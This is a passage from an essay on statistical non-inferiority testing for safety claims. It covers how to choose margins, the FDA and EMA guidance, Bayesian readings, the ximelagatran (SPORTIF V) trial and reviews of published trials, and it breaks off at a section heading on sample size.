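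Defenders reply that a test should match the claim. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, argues that a one-sided test has the same false-positive rate as a two-sided test at the same level, and more power if the researcher predicted the direction correctly. Hales limits the argument to publicly preregistered tests, which deals with the first objection. *On the use of one‐sided statistical tests in biomedical research* adds that when only one direction matters in practice, a two-sided test will miss too many real effects.

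In studies of harm, missing a real effect can benefit the sponsor. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a two-sided test at 5% is more lenient than a one-sided test at 5%, because an increase has to be larger to count as significant. In the earlier example with 200 trials of each system, a system that failed 7% of the time instead of 4% passed a one-sided test 63% of the time and would pass a two-sided test about 74% of the time. A two-sided test is the more cautious choice when the sponsor wants a significant result.

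*One sided and two sided hypothesis tests* describes a safety analysis that compared miscarriage rates after a vaccine against human papillomavirus with rates after a hepatitis A vaccine. The investigators used a one-sided test because a lower miscarriage rate would not have been a safety concern, and the p-value was 0.16. Testing in that direction made sense, but the null hypothesis was still that the two rates were equal, so the p-value alone does not show how large an increase the trial could have missed. Under the normal approximation, a one-sided p-value of 0.16 puts the estimate about one standard error above zero, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about three times the estimated increase. Whether that limit is reassuring depends on the size of the estimate and on how large an increase would be tolerable.

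The objections are strongest against a one-sided superiority test. Suppose a developer tests only whether the new system is safer than the old one, and the new system fails twice as often. The test finds no evidence of improvement, but it would probably find the same for an equally safe system, and the two situations call for very different responses. A non-inferiority test cannot distinguish a harm rate well above the margin from an inconclusive result. Either way, the developer has not supported the claim and should not release the system on the strength of the study, so the release decision meets Ruxton and Neuhäuser's condition.

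Halving the p-value is also less of a danger, because there is no sensible two-sided test to halve it from. A two-sided test of d = 2 would count strong evidence that the new system is much safer against the null hypothesis, just as it would count strong evidence that the system is much worse. Researchers may still be tempted to make their claim easier to support by choosing a 5% error rate over a 2.5% one. Hurlbert and Lombardi would prefer researchers to drop fixed error rates, but they accept that such rates suit industrial quality control, where people take different actions depending on which side of a threshold the p-value falls. Deciding whether to release or withhold a system likewise requires a choice between two actions.

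### Where the interval can lie

A one-sided interval is enough for the test, but it has no lower limit, so readers cannot see whether the new system is significantly worse than the old one. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, studied how much this and other conventions matter. They collected 163 non-inferiority trials published in the five highest-impact general medical journals between 2011 and 2016. About a third used an error rate higher than the usual 2.5%. They recalculated a two-sided 95% interval for each of the 182 comparisons in these trials and noted where it lay relative to zero and the margin.

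The table gives their counts, and a positive difference favours the old treatment. The no-detected-harm rule here uses a one-sided level of 2.5% so that both verdicts can be read from the same interval.

| Position of the 95% interval | Non-inferiority test | No-detected-harm rule | Comparisons in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 0 | passes | passes | 28 |
| Crosses 0, upper limit below Δ | passes | passes | 113 |
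| Entirely between 0 and Δ | passes | fails | 3 |
| Crosses both 0 and Δ | fails | passes | 19 |
| Lower limit between 0 and Δ, upper limit above Δ | fails | fails | 15 |
| Entirely above Δ | fails | fails | 4 |

The two rules give different results for 22 of the comparisons. In 19, the study was too imprecise to rule out either no difference or an unacceptable one, as in the developer's study of 1,000 trials. In the other three, it was precise enough to show that the new treatment was worse than the old one, but by less than the margin, as in the developer's study of 10,000.

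Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, give examples from cancer medicine. In the ATAC trial, investigators set out to show that the breast cancer drug anastrozole was non-inferior to tamoxifen, and found that it was significantly better. The CARMENA trial tested whether kidney cancer patients could do without surgery if they took the drug sunitinib. The hazard ratio for death without surgery was 0.89, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.10. The whole interval was below the margin of 1.20, so omitting surgery was non-inferior. But the interval included 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not show whether omitting surgery was better.

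The TARGIT-A trial compared radiotherapy during breast cancer surgery with conventional radiotherapy afterwards, and allowed up to 2.5 percentage points more local recurrences at five years. There were 24 recurrences in the group treated during surgery and 11 in the conventional group. The difference was 1.21 points, with an interval from 0.33 to 2.09. Because the whole interval lay between zero and the 2.5-point margin, the new treatment was non-inferior even though the increase in recurrences was statistically significant. Over the full follow-up, with a median of 8.6 years, the difference grew to 3.19 points. In a secondary analysis that counted deaths from any cause along with recurrences, the difference was not significant.

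Cuzick and Sasieni want investigators to report the ordinary comparison with zero alongside the non-inferiority result. If the new treatment is significantly worse, they also want clear evidence that it has some other benefit. This seems right for safety claims too. A small extra risk may be worth accepting for another benefit, but the non-inferiority test cannot show that the user gets one. In 11% of the trials that Aberegg and colleagues reviewed, the report named no advantage of the new treatment and the reviewers could not infer one.

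An interval that includes the margin Δ but lies entirely above zero shows that the new system is worse, but not that it is worse by Δ or more. Such a result is easy to misread as leaving open whether the new system is worse at all. One trial in the review compared antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis and set a margin of 24 percentage points. Treatment failed more often with antibiotics by 27 points, with a 95% interval from about 21 to 33. Because the lower limit was below 24, the formal verdict was "inconclusive". The trial's own one-sided interval had no lower limit to show how far the result was from zero.

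Aberegg and colleagues argue that the CONSORT scheme for interpreting non-inferiority trials favours whichever treatment is labelled new. A new treatment counts as superior if it is significantly better by any amount, but as inferior only if the whole interval lies beyond the margin. They counted 28 results that significantly favoured the new treatment and 22 that significantly favoured the old one, but only four of those 22 count as "inferior" under the scheme. The other 18 are about 10% of the comparisons, although the paper's abstract gives 12%. Four of the eight interval positions that CONSORT distinguishes would get a materially different verdict if the labels "new" and "old" were swapped.

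Defenders of the scheme say that the labels are not arbitrary, because one treatment is newer. Aberegg and colleagues reply that in some trials the "new" treatment was an existing one or even a placebo. They suggest either calling any treatment superior if it is significantly better, whatever the size of the difference, or replacing non-inferiority trials with equivalence trials. The first suggestion would correct the labels without changing the test. The second is unsuitable for claims about harm, since a new system that was much safer would fail an equivalence test.

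An interval can also support a stronger claim than the study set out to test. After 10,000 trials the upper limit was 1.16 points, so the developer could say that the data rule out an increase of 1.2 points as well as one of 2. For a single outcome this does not raise the error rate, because all such statements are true whenever the upper limit lies above the true difference, which happens 97.5% of the time. The EMA draft warns that the error rate can rise when the trial's formal testing plan also includes secondary outcomes. It treats testing for superiority after showing non-inferiority as shrinking the margin to zero, and says sponsors should plan for that in advance. Switching a failed superiority trial to non-inferiority afterwards is a more serious problem, because the sponsor can then choose the margin to fit the data.

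### Testing three claims together

Investigators can also build the extra conclusions into the test. McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson (2017) discuss two earlier procedures, by Kaiser and by Jones and Tukey, that each allow three decisions about a single quantity. *Three‐sided hypothesis testing* (Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, 2010) extended the approach to margins by testing inferiority, equivalence and superiority at the same time.

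Their method divides the possible values of d into three non-overlapping regions: worse by more than Δ, within Δ either way, and better by more than Δ. "Superiority" here means an improvement larger than Δ, which is stricter than the usual meaning. The analyst tests each region as a null hypothesis and concludes that d lies in one of the regions not rejected. Each test can be run at the full 5% without a correction. Three tests at 5% normally carry a greater than 5% chance of at least one false rejection, but here d lies in only one region, so only one of the null hypotheses can be true.

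Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, explain how to do this with two intervals:

- If the 90% interval lies entirely within the margins, the difference is too small to matter.
- If the 95% interval lies entirely beyond one margin, the difference is large enough to matter, in that direction.
- Otherwise the study is inconclusive.

The second rule needs the wider interval because, when the true difference is inside the margins, the estimate can still be much too high or much too low, and the analyst has to split the 5% between these two errors. The first rule needs no split because the analyst must reject both outer regions before declaring the difference small.

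After 10,000 trials of each system, the developer's 90% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.1 points, so the difference is too small to matter when Δ is 2. After 1,000 trials of each, the interval runs from −0.9 to 2.1 and the study is inconclusive. The developer can still reject differences below −2 and conclude that the new system is not safer by 2 points or more.

Isager and Fitzgerald point out that researchers sometimes combine an ordinary significance test with an equivalence test, and conclude that a difference is large if it is significant and the equivalence test fails to show equivalence. The appendicitis trial illustrates why that does not follow. Three-sided testing separates "worse" from "worse by more than Δ" and treats the old and new systems symmetrically, which answers part of Aberegg and colleagues' complaint. But it does not single out a difference that is above zero and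 within the margin, so a reader of the TARGIT-A result would still need the ordinary comparison.

Goeman and colleagues note that their approach has more power to show non-inferiority than the usual two-sided approach. This is because it tests the region beyond the margin one-sidedly at the full 5%. A regulator who wants a 2.5% error rate can run the whole procedure at 2.5%, but the procedure then loses that extra power.

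### The Bayesian reading

None of these tests gives the probability that the new system is acceptable. To calculate that probability, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of d was before the study, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution.

Suppose the prior is flat, so that every value of d is equally plausible at the start. After the developer's first study, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 points and a standard deviation of 0.91. The probability that d is below Δ is then

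P(d < 2) = Φ((2 − 0.6)/0.91) ≈ 94%

The posterior probability that the new system is non-inferior is about 94%, which is one minus the p-value of about 0.06. A developer who required a posterior probability of 97.5% would therefore reach the same conclusion as with a one-sided test at 2.5%. The posterior also gives about a 25% chance that the new system is safer than the old one, a 68% chance that it is worse by less than 2 points, and a 6% chance that it is worse by 2 points or more.

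The last figure, about 6%, is the q in the earlier comparison of expected losses. At that value, releasing the system has the lower expected loss unless a wrong release is more than about 15 times as bad as wrongly withholding an acceptable system. A developer who thinks a wrong release is 10 times as bad should release, and one who thinks it is 20 times as bad should wait. Choosing a threshold this way requires an explicit judgement about consequences, which the conventional error rates leave out.

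The difficulty is choosing the prior. A developer who regards the new version as a minor modification might use a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Aberegg and colleagues' review gives some support for centring it on zero, since 95 estimates favoured the new treatment and 87 the old one. With this prior, the probability that d is below 2 rises to 99.4% after the study. But it was already 97.7% before the study, so the developer would have met a 97.5% threshold with no data. A critic who suspected that the modification had made the system worse might centre the same distribution on 2 points, in which case the probability would rise from 50% to about 87%.

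*Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* proposes using the Bayes factor to separate the data's contribution from the starting odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if d is below Δ, divided by their probability if d is not below Δ. It is about 3.6 with the developer's prior and 6.9 with the critic's. These differ because the Bayes factor still depends on how each prior spreads its probability over the values above and below Δ. With either prior, the study favours non-inferiority only moderately, so most of the developer's 99.4% came from the prior. A sponsor who wants to rely on a posterior probability should therefore fix the prior before the study, as it would the margin, and also report the result under a sceptic's prior.

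## Setting the margin

The calculations so far assume the developer's margin of 2 percentage points. With a margin of 2.5 points, the first study of 1,000 trials of each system would have passed, because its upper limit was 2.4. Whoever chooses the margin can therefore decide the result, so the choice needs a reason that outsiders can check. Regulators' most detailed rules for setting margins cover trials of whether a new drug works, and only some of the reasoning behind them applies to harm.

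### Efficacy margins: M1 and M2

When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so the sponsor compares the new drug with the existing one, the comparator, and tries to show that the new drug's benefit is not much smaller. A new drug that lost the comparator's whole benefit would be no better than a placebo, which limits how large the margin can be. The FDA calls this limit M1, the entire effect over placebo that the comparator can be assumed to have in the new study. The trial normally tests a margin called M2, the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors thought a bigger loss unimportant, because a trial with such a margin could not show that the new drug has any effect.

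The new trial has no placebo group, so M1 has to come from earlier studies. The analyst pools the placebo-controlled trials of the comparator and uses the end of the 95% confidence interval closest to no effect as M1. The FDA wants all relevant trials in the pool, because leaving out one that found no effect would inflate M1. A single earlier trial cannot show how much the effect varies between studies, so the FDA suggests a cautious sponsor could use a 99% interval in that case.

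The EMA draft works through an example in which the comparator beats placebo by 13 units, with an interval from 10 to 16. M1 is therefore 10 units. A sponsor who wants to preserve at least 60% of the effect can afford to lose 40% of it:

M2 = (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 units

In the new trial, patients on the new drug do 5 units better than those on the comparator, with an interval from −1 to 11. The lower limit is above −4, so the sponsor can conclude that the new drug preserves at least 60% of the comparator's benefit, as long as the comparator's true effect is at least 10 units. If the true effect is 13, a loss of 4 would leave 69% of it.

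The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In pooled trials, the comparator, streptokinase, reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug should not lose more than half of the 2.1-point benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

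Sometimes the past evidence does not support any margin. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the largest, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on placebo. The pooled relative risk was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, the FDA concluded that aspirin could not be the comparator in a non-inferiority trial of mortality. For bacterial pneumonia, there are no placebo-controlled trials of antibiotics, but the effect is so large that old hospital series are enough to support a margin. In studies from the 1920s to the 1960s, 31% to 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of treated patients. The FDA accepts a margin of about 10 percentage points for deaths from this disease.

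### The constancy assumption

M1 describes how well the comparator worked in the past. The constancy assumption is that the comparator works as well in the new study as it did in the studies used to set the margin. If the comparator's effect in the EMA's example has since shrunk from 13 units to 5, a loss of 4 units would leave only 20% of the benefit. If the effect has shrunk to 3 units, a drug that is worse than placebo could pass.

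Effects can shrink because other care improves, the trial enrols different patients or doctors define the outcome differently. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in repeated trials. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the usual treatment, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still help as much alongside them. The new trial has no placebo group, so it cannot measure this directly.

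A sponsor can allow for this by reducing M1. The FDA warns against automatically halving it and asks that any reduction be based on specific concerns backed by data. For example, if the old trials found a smaller effect in women and the new trial has many more women, M1 may need to be lower. The EMA expects the preserved fraction to be clearly above zero, partly to protect against failures of constancy.

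### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

Regulators describe two ways to combine the old and new evidence. Both estimate the new drug's advantage over placebo by adding its advantage over the comparator to the comparator's advantage over placebo. In the EMA's example, the sum is 5 + 13 = 18 units. The methods differ in how they treat the uncertainty in the two estimates.

The fixed-margin method is the one described above. It sets the margin from the historical interval and then compares the new trial's interval with it. This has the same effect as adding the two standard errors:

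3.06 + 1.53 = 4.59

The synthesis method treats the two estimates as independent and combines them in a single step, which gives a smaller standard error:

√(3.06² + 1.53²) = 3.42

The 95% interval for the new drug's advantage over placebo runs from 9.0 to 27.0 units with the fixed-margin method and from 11.3 to 24.7 with the synthesis method. Both lead to the same conclusion here. But if the new drug had looked 5 units worse than the comparator, its estimated advantage over placebo with the synthesis method would be 8 units, with a lower limit of 1.3, and we would conclude that it works. With the fixed-margin method it would fail, because the lower limit of the comparison between the two drugs would be −11, beyond the largest allowable margin of 10.

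If the constancy assumption holds exactly, the synthesis method is more efficient and the fixed-margin method is needlessly strict. The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for M1 because the extra strictness allows for small departures from constancy, and accepts the synthesis method for M2. The EMA points out that the size of this allowance depends on the new trial's standard error, so nobody knows in advance whether it will be enough. The synthesis method also specifies only a fraction to preserve rather than a margin in units, so doctors cannot judge beforehand whether the loss is tolerable. This rules it out for most claims about harm, where the main decision is how large an increase to tolerate.

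### Is M2 arbitrary?

Statisticians in the drug industry objected to M2 when the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010. In *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) called the choice of M2 subjective and often poorly understood, and predicted that companies with different advisers would arrive at different values. It also saw a double standard, because a drug tested against placebo only has to show some effect, whereas one tested against a comparator also has to preserve a share of the comparator's effect. EFSPI wanted the FDA to require sponsors to rule out only M1.

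In its final guidance, the FDA defends M2 on ethical grounds. It argues that sponsors run these trials because denying seriously ill patients an effective treatment would be wrong, and that for the same reason a new drug should not lose most of that treatment's effect. The FDA also quotes a 1995 policy statement that a new therapy for a life-threatening disease must be as effective as those already approved. This fairly answers the charge of a double standard, since placebo trials are mostly limited to conditions where going untreated does no serious harm.

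M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss of the comparator's effect, is more open to the charge of subjectivity than M1, the whole of that effect. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* noted that the final version did not redefine M2. The FDA is more flexible about M2 because it considers it a matter of clinical judgement. A trial that shows 48% preservation instead of the planned 50% may be acceptable, but one that fails to rule out a loss of M1 normally is not. Trials of the cancer drug Xeloda aimed to show that it preserved half of the comparator's effect on survival. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39%, but the other ruled out only a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed the criterion because there were two trials, and also gave weight to better tumour responses and the drug's chemical similarity to the comparator.

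The EMA draft partly agrees with the critics. It says that preserving a fraction of the effect is not in itself a clinical justification, because someone still has to consider what losing the rest would mean for patients. If the comparator has a very large effect, losing 40% of it could be disastrous. But dropping M2 would still involve a judgement about acceptable loss, with the answer fixed at the most lenient value. In the EMA's example, a sponsor could then accept a loss of up to 10 units.

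### Why harm needs a different justification

Most comparisons of harm have nothing that corresponds to M1. Suppose an old painkiller causes stomach bleeding in 1% of patients. The bleeding is not a benefit that a new painkiller could preserve a share of. A sponsor could set the margin at half of the old drug's excess harm over placebo, but then a more dangerous old drug would allow the new one to do more extra harm.

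Historical data give a ceiling for the margin only when the product is meant to prevent harm, as an automatic braking system is. If the old version prevents 40% of certain crashes, a new version that prevents none is clearly unacceptable, so evidence about cars without the system gives the ceiling.

The FDA guidance does not cover safety. The EMA draft says that a safety margin should have a clinical justification, for example "an acceptable increase in risk", but gives no formula. Regulators have sometimes set numerical limits for a particular class of product, such as the FDA's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 for the relative cardiovascular risk of new diabetes drugs. A developer without such a rule has to justify the margin by the consequences of the extra risk it would allow.

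Comparing harm directly between the old and new systems does not require inferring how either would have done against a placebo, so it does not rely on constancy in the same way. The developer still has to assume a harm rate for the old system when choosing the margin, and the study may show that assumption to be wrong.

Some of the EMA's advice on efficacy is useful here too. The agency tells sponsors to cite earlier trials in which people judged a difference of a given size to be unimportant, and to consult experts and patient representatives. A developer can use its own record in the same way. If it withdrew an earlier version because failures had risen by 1 point, it will struggle to argue that a rise of 2 points is tolerable now.

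### Compensating benefits

People accept extra risk when they get something for it. Suppose that the developer's new system completes 10 more tasks in every 100 than the old one, and that users consider one serious failure as bad as losing five completed tasks. The new system leaves them better off as long as the failure rate rises by less than 10/5 = 2 points. More generally, the break-even increase is

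Δ_max = b/h

where b is the extra benefit per use and h is the loss from one failure, in the same units. This gives harm a ceiling that works somewhat like M1. An increase of Δ_max would cancel the whole benefit of switching, so the margin should normally be smaller.

This argument is weaker when the developer sets the margin, because b is then usually a forecast by the party that hopes to sell the product. If the new system turns out to complete only four more tasks in every 100, the break-even increase is 0.8 points, and a successful test with a margin of 2 no longer shows that users gain.

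Regulators disagree about how far an expected benefit can justify a wider margin. The FDA's possible reasons for a larger M2 include fewer serious side effects and better tolerability. The EMA draft says that sponsors may not use assumed advantages to justify a wider margin when they plan a trial. They should instead demonstrate the advantage in the trial, so that it can be weighed in the overall assessment of benefits and risks. Both agencies are writing about efficacy, but the EMA's rule seems better for safety as well, because it does not reward optimistic forecasts. A developer can test for both non-inferiority and the promised benefit in the same study, and claim a net gain only if the study shows both.

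The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A patient who accepts more nausea for better pain relief experiences both, but a pedestrian injured by a faster delivery vehicle gets none of the benefit and may reasonably object to a margin based on customers' convenience.

### The number of people exposed

A margin that looks small in percentage points can allow many injuries. An increase of 2 points means 20,000 extra failures per million uses. That might be tolerable if each failure makes someone restart a task, but not if it puts someone in hospital.

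A developer could set the margin by dividing the number of extra injuries it would accept by the number of uses it expects. A limit of 100 extra injuries in a million uses gives a margin of 0.01 percentage points. With 10 million uses, the same limit gives a margin of 0.001 percentage points.

The limit may not need to stay fixed as use grows, because the benefits grow too, and each user faces the same trade-off whether the product has a thousand users or a billion. A fixed limit needs a further reason, such as a compensation fund that can pay only so many claims. Wider use clearly makes more evidence worth collecting. An undetected increase of 0.1 percentage points causes 10 extra failures in 10,000 uses but 10,000 in 10 million, so a developer expecting 10 million uses should be willing to pay for a much larger study with a tighter margin.

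### Expected loss

A margin sets a sharp cutoff even though harm increases gradually. With a margin of 2 points, an increase of 1.9 is acceptable and an increase of 2.1 is not, although the second does barely more damage. An expected-loss analysis avoids this cutoff by weighting the harm from each possible increase by its probability.

Suppose the developer values the new system's advantages at $10 per use and puts the cost of a serious failure at $1,000. The break-even increase in the failure rate is then 1 percentage point. After the first study, with a flat prior, the expected increase is 0.6 points, which costs $6 per use, so releasing the system has an expected gain of $4 per use. Yet the system would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, since the upper limit on the increase is 2.4 points.

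The two approaches give different answers because they treat uncertainty differently. There is about a one in three chance that the true increase exceeds 1 point and users are worse off. Under the expected-loss calculation, this chance is acceptable because the likely gains outweigh it, while the test requires strong evidence that there is no net loss. The expected-loss calculation is hard to argue against if delay would cause significant losses and further trials are impossible. The test is easier to justify when the harm is irreversible, when more trials are cheap, or when the $10 and the $1,000 come from someone with a stake in the answer. The developer can still use the break-even figure to justify the margin, whichever approach it uses for the final decision.

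### Margins chosen because they are achievable

A well-justified margin may be too small to test. Suppose the margin is the limit of 100 extra injuries per million uses, and injuries happen in 4% of uses of the old system. To have a 90% chance of showing that an equally safe new system is non-inferior, the developer would need about 80 million trials of each system. With a margin of 2 percentage points, it would need about 2,000 of each. This difference tempts developers to choose the larger margin first and look for a justification afterwards.

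The EMA draft says that when a feasible trial cannot exclude a difference that matters, it is not good practice to define an "arbitrary achievable margin" and use it to claim success. The sponsor should instead acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. The FDA is more accommodating. It says that M2 in large cardiovascular trials rarely requires the new treatment to keep more than half of the comparator's effect, even where a stricter margin would be clinically reasonable, because a stricter margin would usually make the trial infeasible.

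The FDA's position has some merit for efficacy, where M1 still guarantees that the drug does some good. A harm margin usually has no equivalent guarantee, so if feasibility sets the margin, nothing limits how wide it can be. Under the EMA's rule, the developer can still run the study it can afford and report how large an increase in harm the data rule out, but it should not describe the result as "no less safe".

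### Absolute and relative margins

The developer's margin of 2 points is absolute, because it limits the difference between the two systems' harm rates. A relative margin limits their ratio. If the old system's harm rate is 4%, an absolute margin of 2 points and a relative margin of 50% both set the new system's limit at 6%, but they set different limits if the old system's rate is anything else.

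| Failure rate, old system | Highest rate a 2-point margin allows | As a multiple of the old rate | Highest rate a relative margin of 1.5 allows | Extra failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 1.1 | 30% | 100,000 |
| 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 6% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 1.5% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 | 0.15% | 500 |

If the old system turns out to fail only 1% of the time, the 2-point margin allows the failure rate to triple. The test also gets easier to pass, because rarer failures make the standard error smaller. With 1,000 trials of each system, a new system that fails 2% of the time, twice as often as the old one, would pass about 45% of the time. A relative margin of 1.5 makes the test too hard to pass instead, and even an equally safe system would pass only about 15% of the time.

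The FDA learned from clot-dissolving drugs that ratios are usually more stable than differences when event rates vary between populations. Mortality in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials had been falling, so the same proportional benefit would save fewer lives per hundred patients, and the margin based on a reduction of 2.1 percentage points was becoming outdated. For the next drug, tenecteplase, the FDA used a relative margin of 1.14. The trial's upper limit was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

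For harm, the size of the absolute increase matters as well as stability. A doubling of injuries from one in a million to two in a million may not matter to anyone. But a developer who picks a margin of 2 percentage points because "half as many failures again" seems tolerable has chosen a relative margin. The 2 points match that increase only if the old system fails 4% of the time, so the developer should notice when its actual failure rate is different.

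### The ximelagatran trial

The choice of scale decided whether the SPORTIF V trial succeeded. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, often take warfarin to prevent strokes. The trial compared warfarin, whose dose doctors have to keep adjusting, with ximelagatran, a fixed-dose pill. It counted strokes and clots that blocked other arteries in 3,922 patients. The trial tested efficacy, but because the outcome was a harm, the arithmetic is the same as for a safety claim.

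*Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* reports a trial with an absolute margin of 2 percentage points per year. In its testimony on the drug, the consumer group Public Citizen said the company had assumed an event rate of 3.1% per year on warfarin, so ximelagatran could have had a rate of up to 5.1% and still counted as non-inferior. Public Citizen considered the trial seriously flawed for this reason.

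Events were much rarer than the company had assumed. 88 patients had one, and *Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review, gives rates of 1.6% per year on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin. The upper limit for the difference was about 1 percentage point per year, well inside the margin, and the American College of Cardiology's *SPORTIF V* (2010) records that the trial met its criterion for non-inferiority. But with warfarin at 1.2%, the margin would have allowed a rate of 3.2%, or 2.7 times as many events.

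The FDA guidance reanalyses the trial with a relative margin. Six earlier trials had compared warfarin with placebo or no treatment. Together they gave a relative risk of 0.361, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527. On the conservative figure of 0.527, a patient who loses warfarin's protection has 1/0.527 = 1.898 times the risk, which is M1. To preserve half of the effect, the FDA halved it on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root:

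M2 = √1.898 ≈ 1.378

EFSPI had asked for square roots in its comments on the draft. Ratios multiply, so two successive increases by a factor of 1.378 give the full 1.898.

The observed ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper limit is above both M2 and M1, so the data could not rule out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo, although the same data had met the trial's own criterion.

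The low event rate explains only part of this, because the margin was too wide from the start. At the planned rate of 3.1%, a 2-point margin corresponds to a ratio of about 1.65, which allows a loss of more than three-quarters of warfarin's conservatively estimated effect. At the observed rate, that entire effect is about 1.1 points per year, so the margin was almost twice as large as the effect.

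When a published critique made similar arguments, the trial's investigators Albers, Diener and colleagues objected in *Trials and Tribulations of Noninferiority* that the critics had neglected the companion trial, SPORTIF III, and the pooled results. In SPORTIF III the event rate was 1.6% per year on ximelagatran and 2.3% on warfarin, although patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. This result is evidence that ximelagatran works, but it does not justify a margin of 2 points.

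In SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had less bleeding of any severity than those on warfarin (37% per year compared with 47%), but 6.0% of them had liver enzymes above three times the normal limit, and the FDA rejected the drug.

### How often the scale changes the verdict

*Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* (Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2024) examined whether other trials had the same problem. It covered 88 non-inferiority trials presented at major cardiology conferences between 2015 and 2022, of which 66 used an absolute margin. In the typical trial, the event rate in the control group was about 17% lower than the investigators had expected.

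One reanalysis converted each trial's absolute margin into the ratio it implied at the expected event rate, and applied that ratio to the observed rate. The SMART-CHOICE trial of drug treatment after coronary stenting, for example, expected events in 4.0% of control patients and allowed 1.8 percentage points more, a ratio of 1.45. The observed rate was 2.5%, so the rescaled margin is 0.45 × 2.5, or about 1.1 points. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 1.3 points, which is inside the original margin but outside the rescaled one.

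Rescaling changed the verdict in 11 of the 48 comparisons where it was possible. Ten no longer showed non-inferiority, and one now did. None of the ten reports included a warning about the problem in its conclusions. The table gives four of the 11, with rates in per cent and margins and limits in percentage points.

| Trial | Expected control rate | Observed control rate | Original margin | Rescaled margin | Upper limit |
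|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-CHOICE | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| CLASP IID | 25.0 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| POPular Genetics | 18.8 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| OPTIMIZE IDE | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

CLASP IID, a trial of devices for repairing heart valves, is the clearest case for rescaling. Its 15-point margin would have allowed the observed event rate to quadruple. The other two trials show that rescaling is not always an improvement. In POPular Genetics, patients in the new group had fewer events than the controls, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 0.7 points. The trial fails after rescaling only because the implied ratio of 1.1 was so strict. Greco and colleagues calculate that meeting it would have taken about 105,000 patients instead of 2,488. In OPTIMIZE IDE, a trial of stents, the old treatment did worse than expected, so the rescaled margin allows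 more extra events than the investigators were willing to accept. It would be odd to let a new product do more additional harm because the old one turned out to be more dangerous.

Greco and colleagues recommend that investigators use a relative margin, either alone or alongside an absolute one. For a claim about harm, requiring both would guard against the old system's failure rate being higher or lower than expected. A developer could specify that the increase must be less than 2 percentage points and also less than 50%. If the old system fails 1% of the time, the relative limit is stricter and allows an increase of 0.5 points. If it fails 10% of the time, the absolute limit is stricter and allows 2 points. Requiring both means a larger study whenever failures are rare.

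### How sponsors justify their margins in practice

Many published trials give no reason for their margin. Althunian, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, examined 273 drug trials published up to early 2015 and could not find out how the margin had been chosen in 158 of them (58%). Only 47 margins came from historical evidence about the comparator, and 13 of these used the fixed-margin method that the FDA recommends. The share of trials using that method rose from 2.5% before the FDA's 2010 draft guidance to 8.2% afterwards, so the guidance seems to have had some influence.

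Another 68 trials gave some other basis for the margin. Of these, 42 used expert opinion and nine reused the margin from a similar trial. Five trials based the margin on earlier results for the *new* drug, which don't show how much of the old drug's effect it would be acceptable for patients to lose.

A larger and more recent review by Sengul, Escobar and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Inferiority Trials*, found some improvement across 823 trials of all kinds published in 2014 and 2019. About 95% stated a margin in both years, and the share that gave a reason for its size rose from 37% to 57%. Appeals to what patients value increased most, from a single trial in 2014 to about a fifth of the trials in 2019. That is encouraging for harm margins, which depend more on such judgements than on historical data. But only 5% of the 2019 trials reported how much of the comparator's effect the margin would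 preserve, so readers of the rest could not easily judge the reasons given.

Margins are often wide. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 trials from registries and leading journals. In trials where the outcome was success or failure, the median margin was 10 percentage points, and the investigators put the old treatment's success rate at 82% on average. A typical trial would therefore have tolerated a rise in failures from about 18% to 28%.

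Gladstone and Vach then simulated how well such margins filter out worse treatments. In their middle scenario, they assumed that 69% of the new treatments entering trials are truly worse than the old ones, if only slightly. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were worse. This result depends on the assumed 69%. Many of the worse treatments that passed were within the margin, so passing them was not a formal error, but the margins were lenient enough to allow it.

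## Sample size and the quality of the comparison

Once the developer has chosen a margin, an error rate and a power, it can calculate roughly how many trials the study needs. The calculation assumes that the measured difference departs from the true one only by chance. Careless work can violate this assumption by making the measured difference smaller than the true one, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Running more trials does not correct this bias.

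### The number of trials

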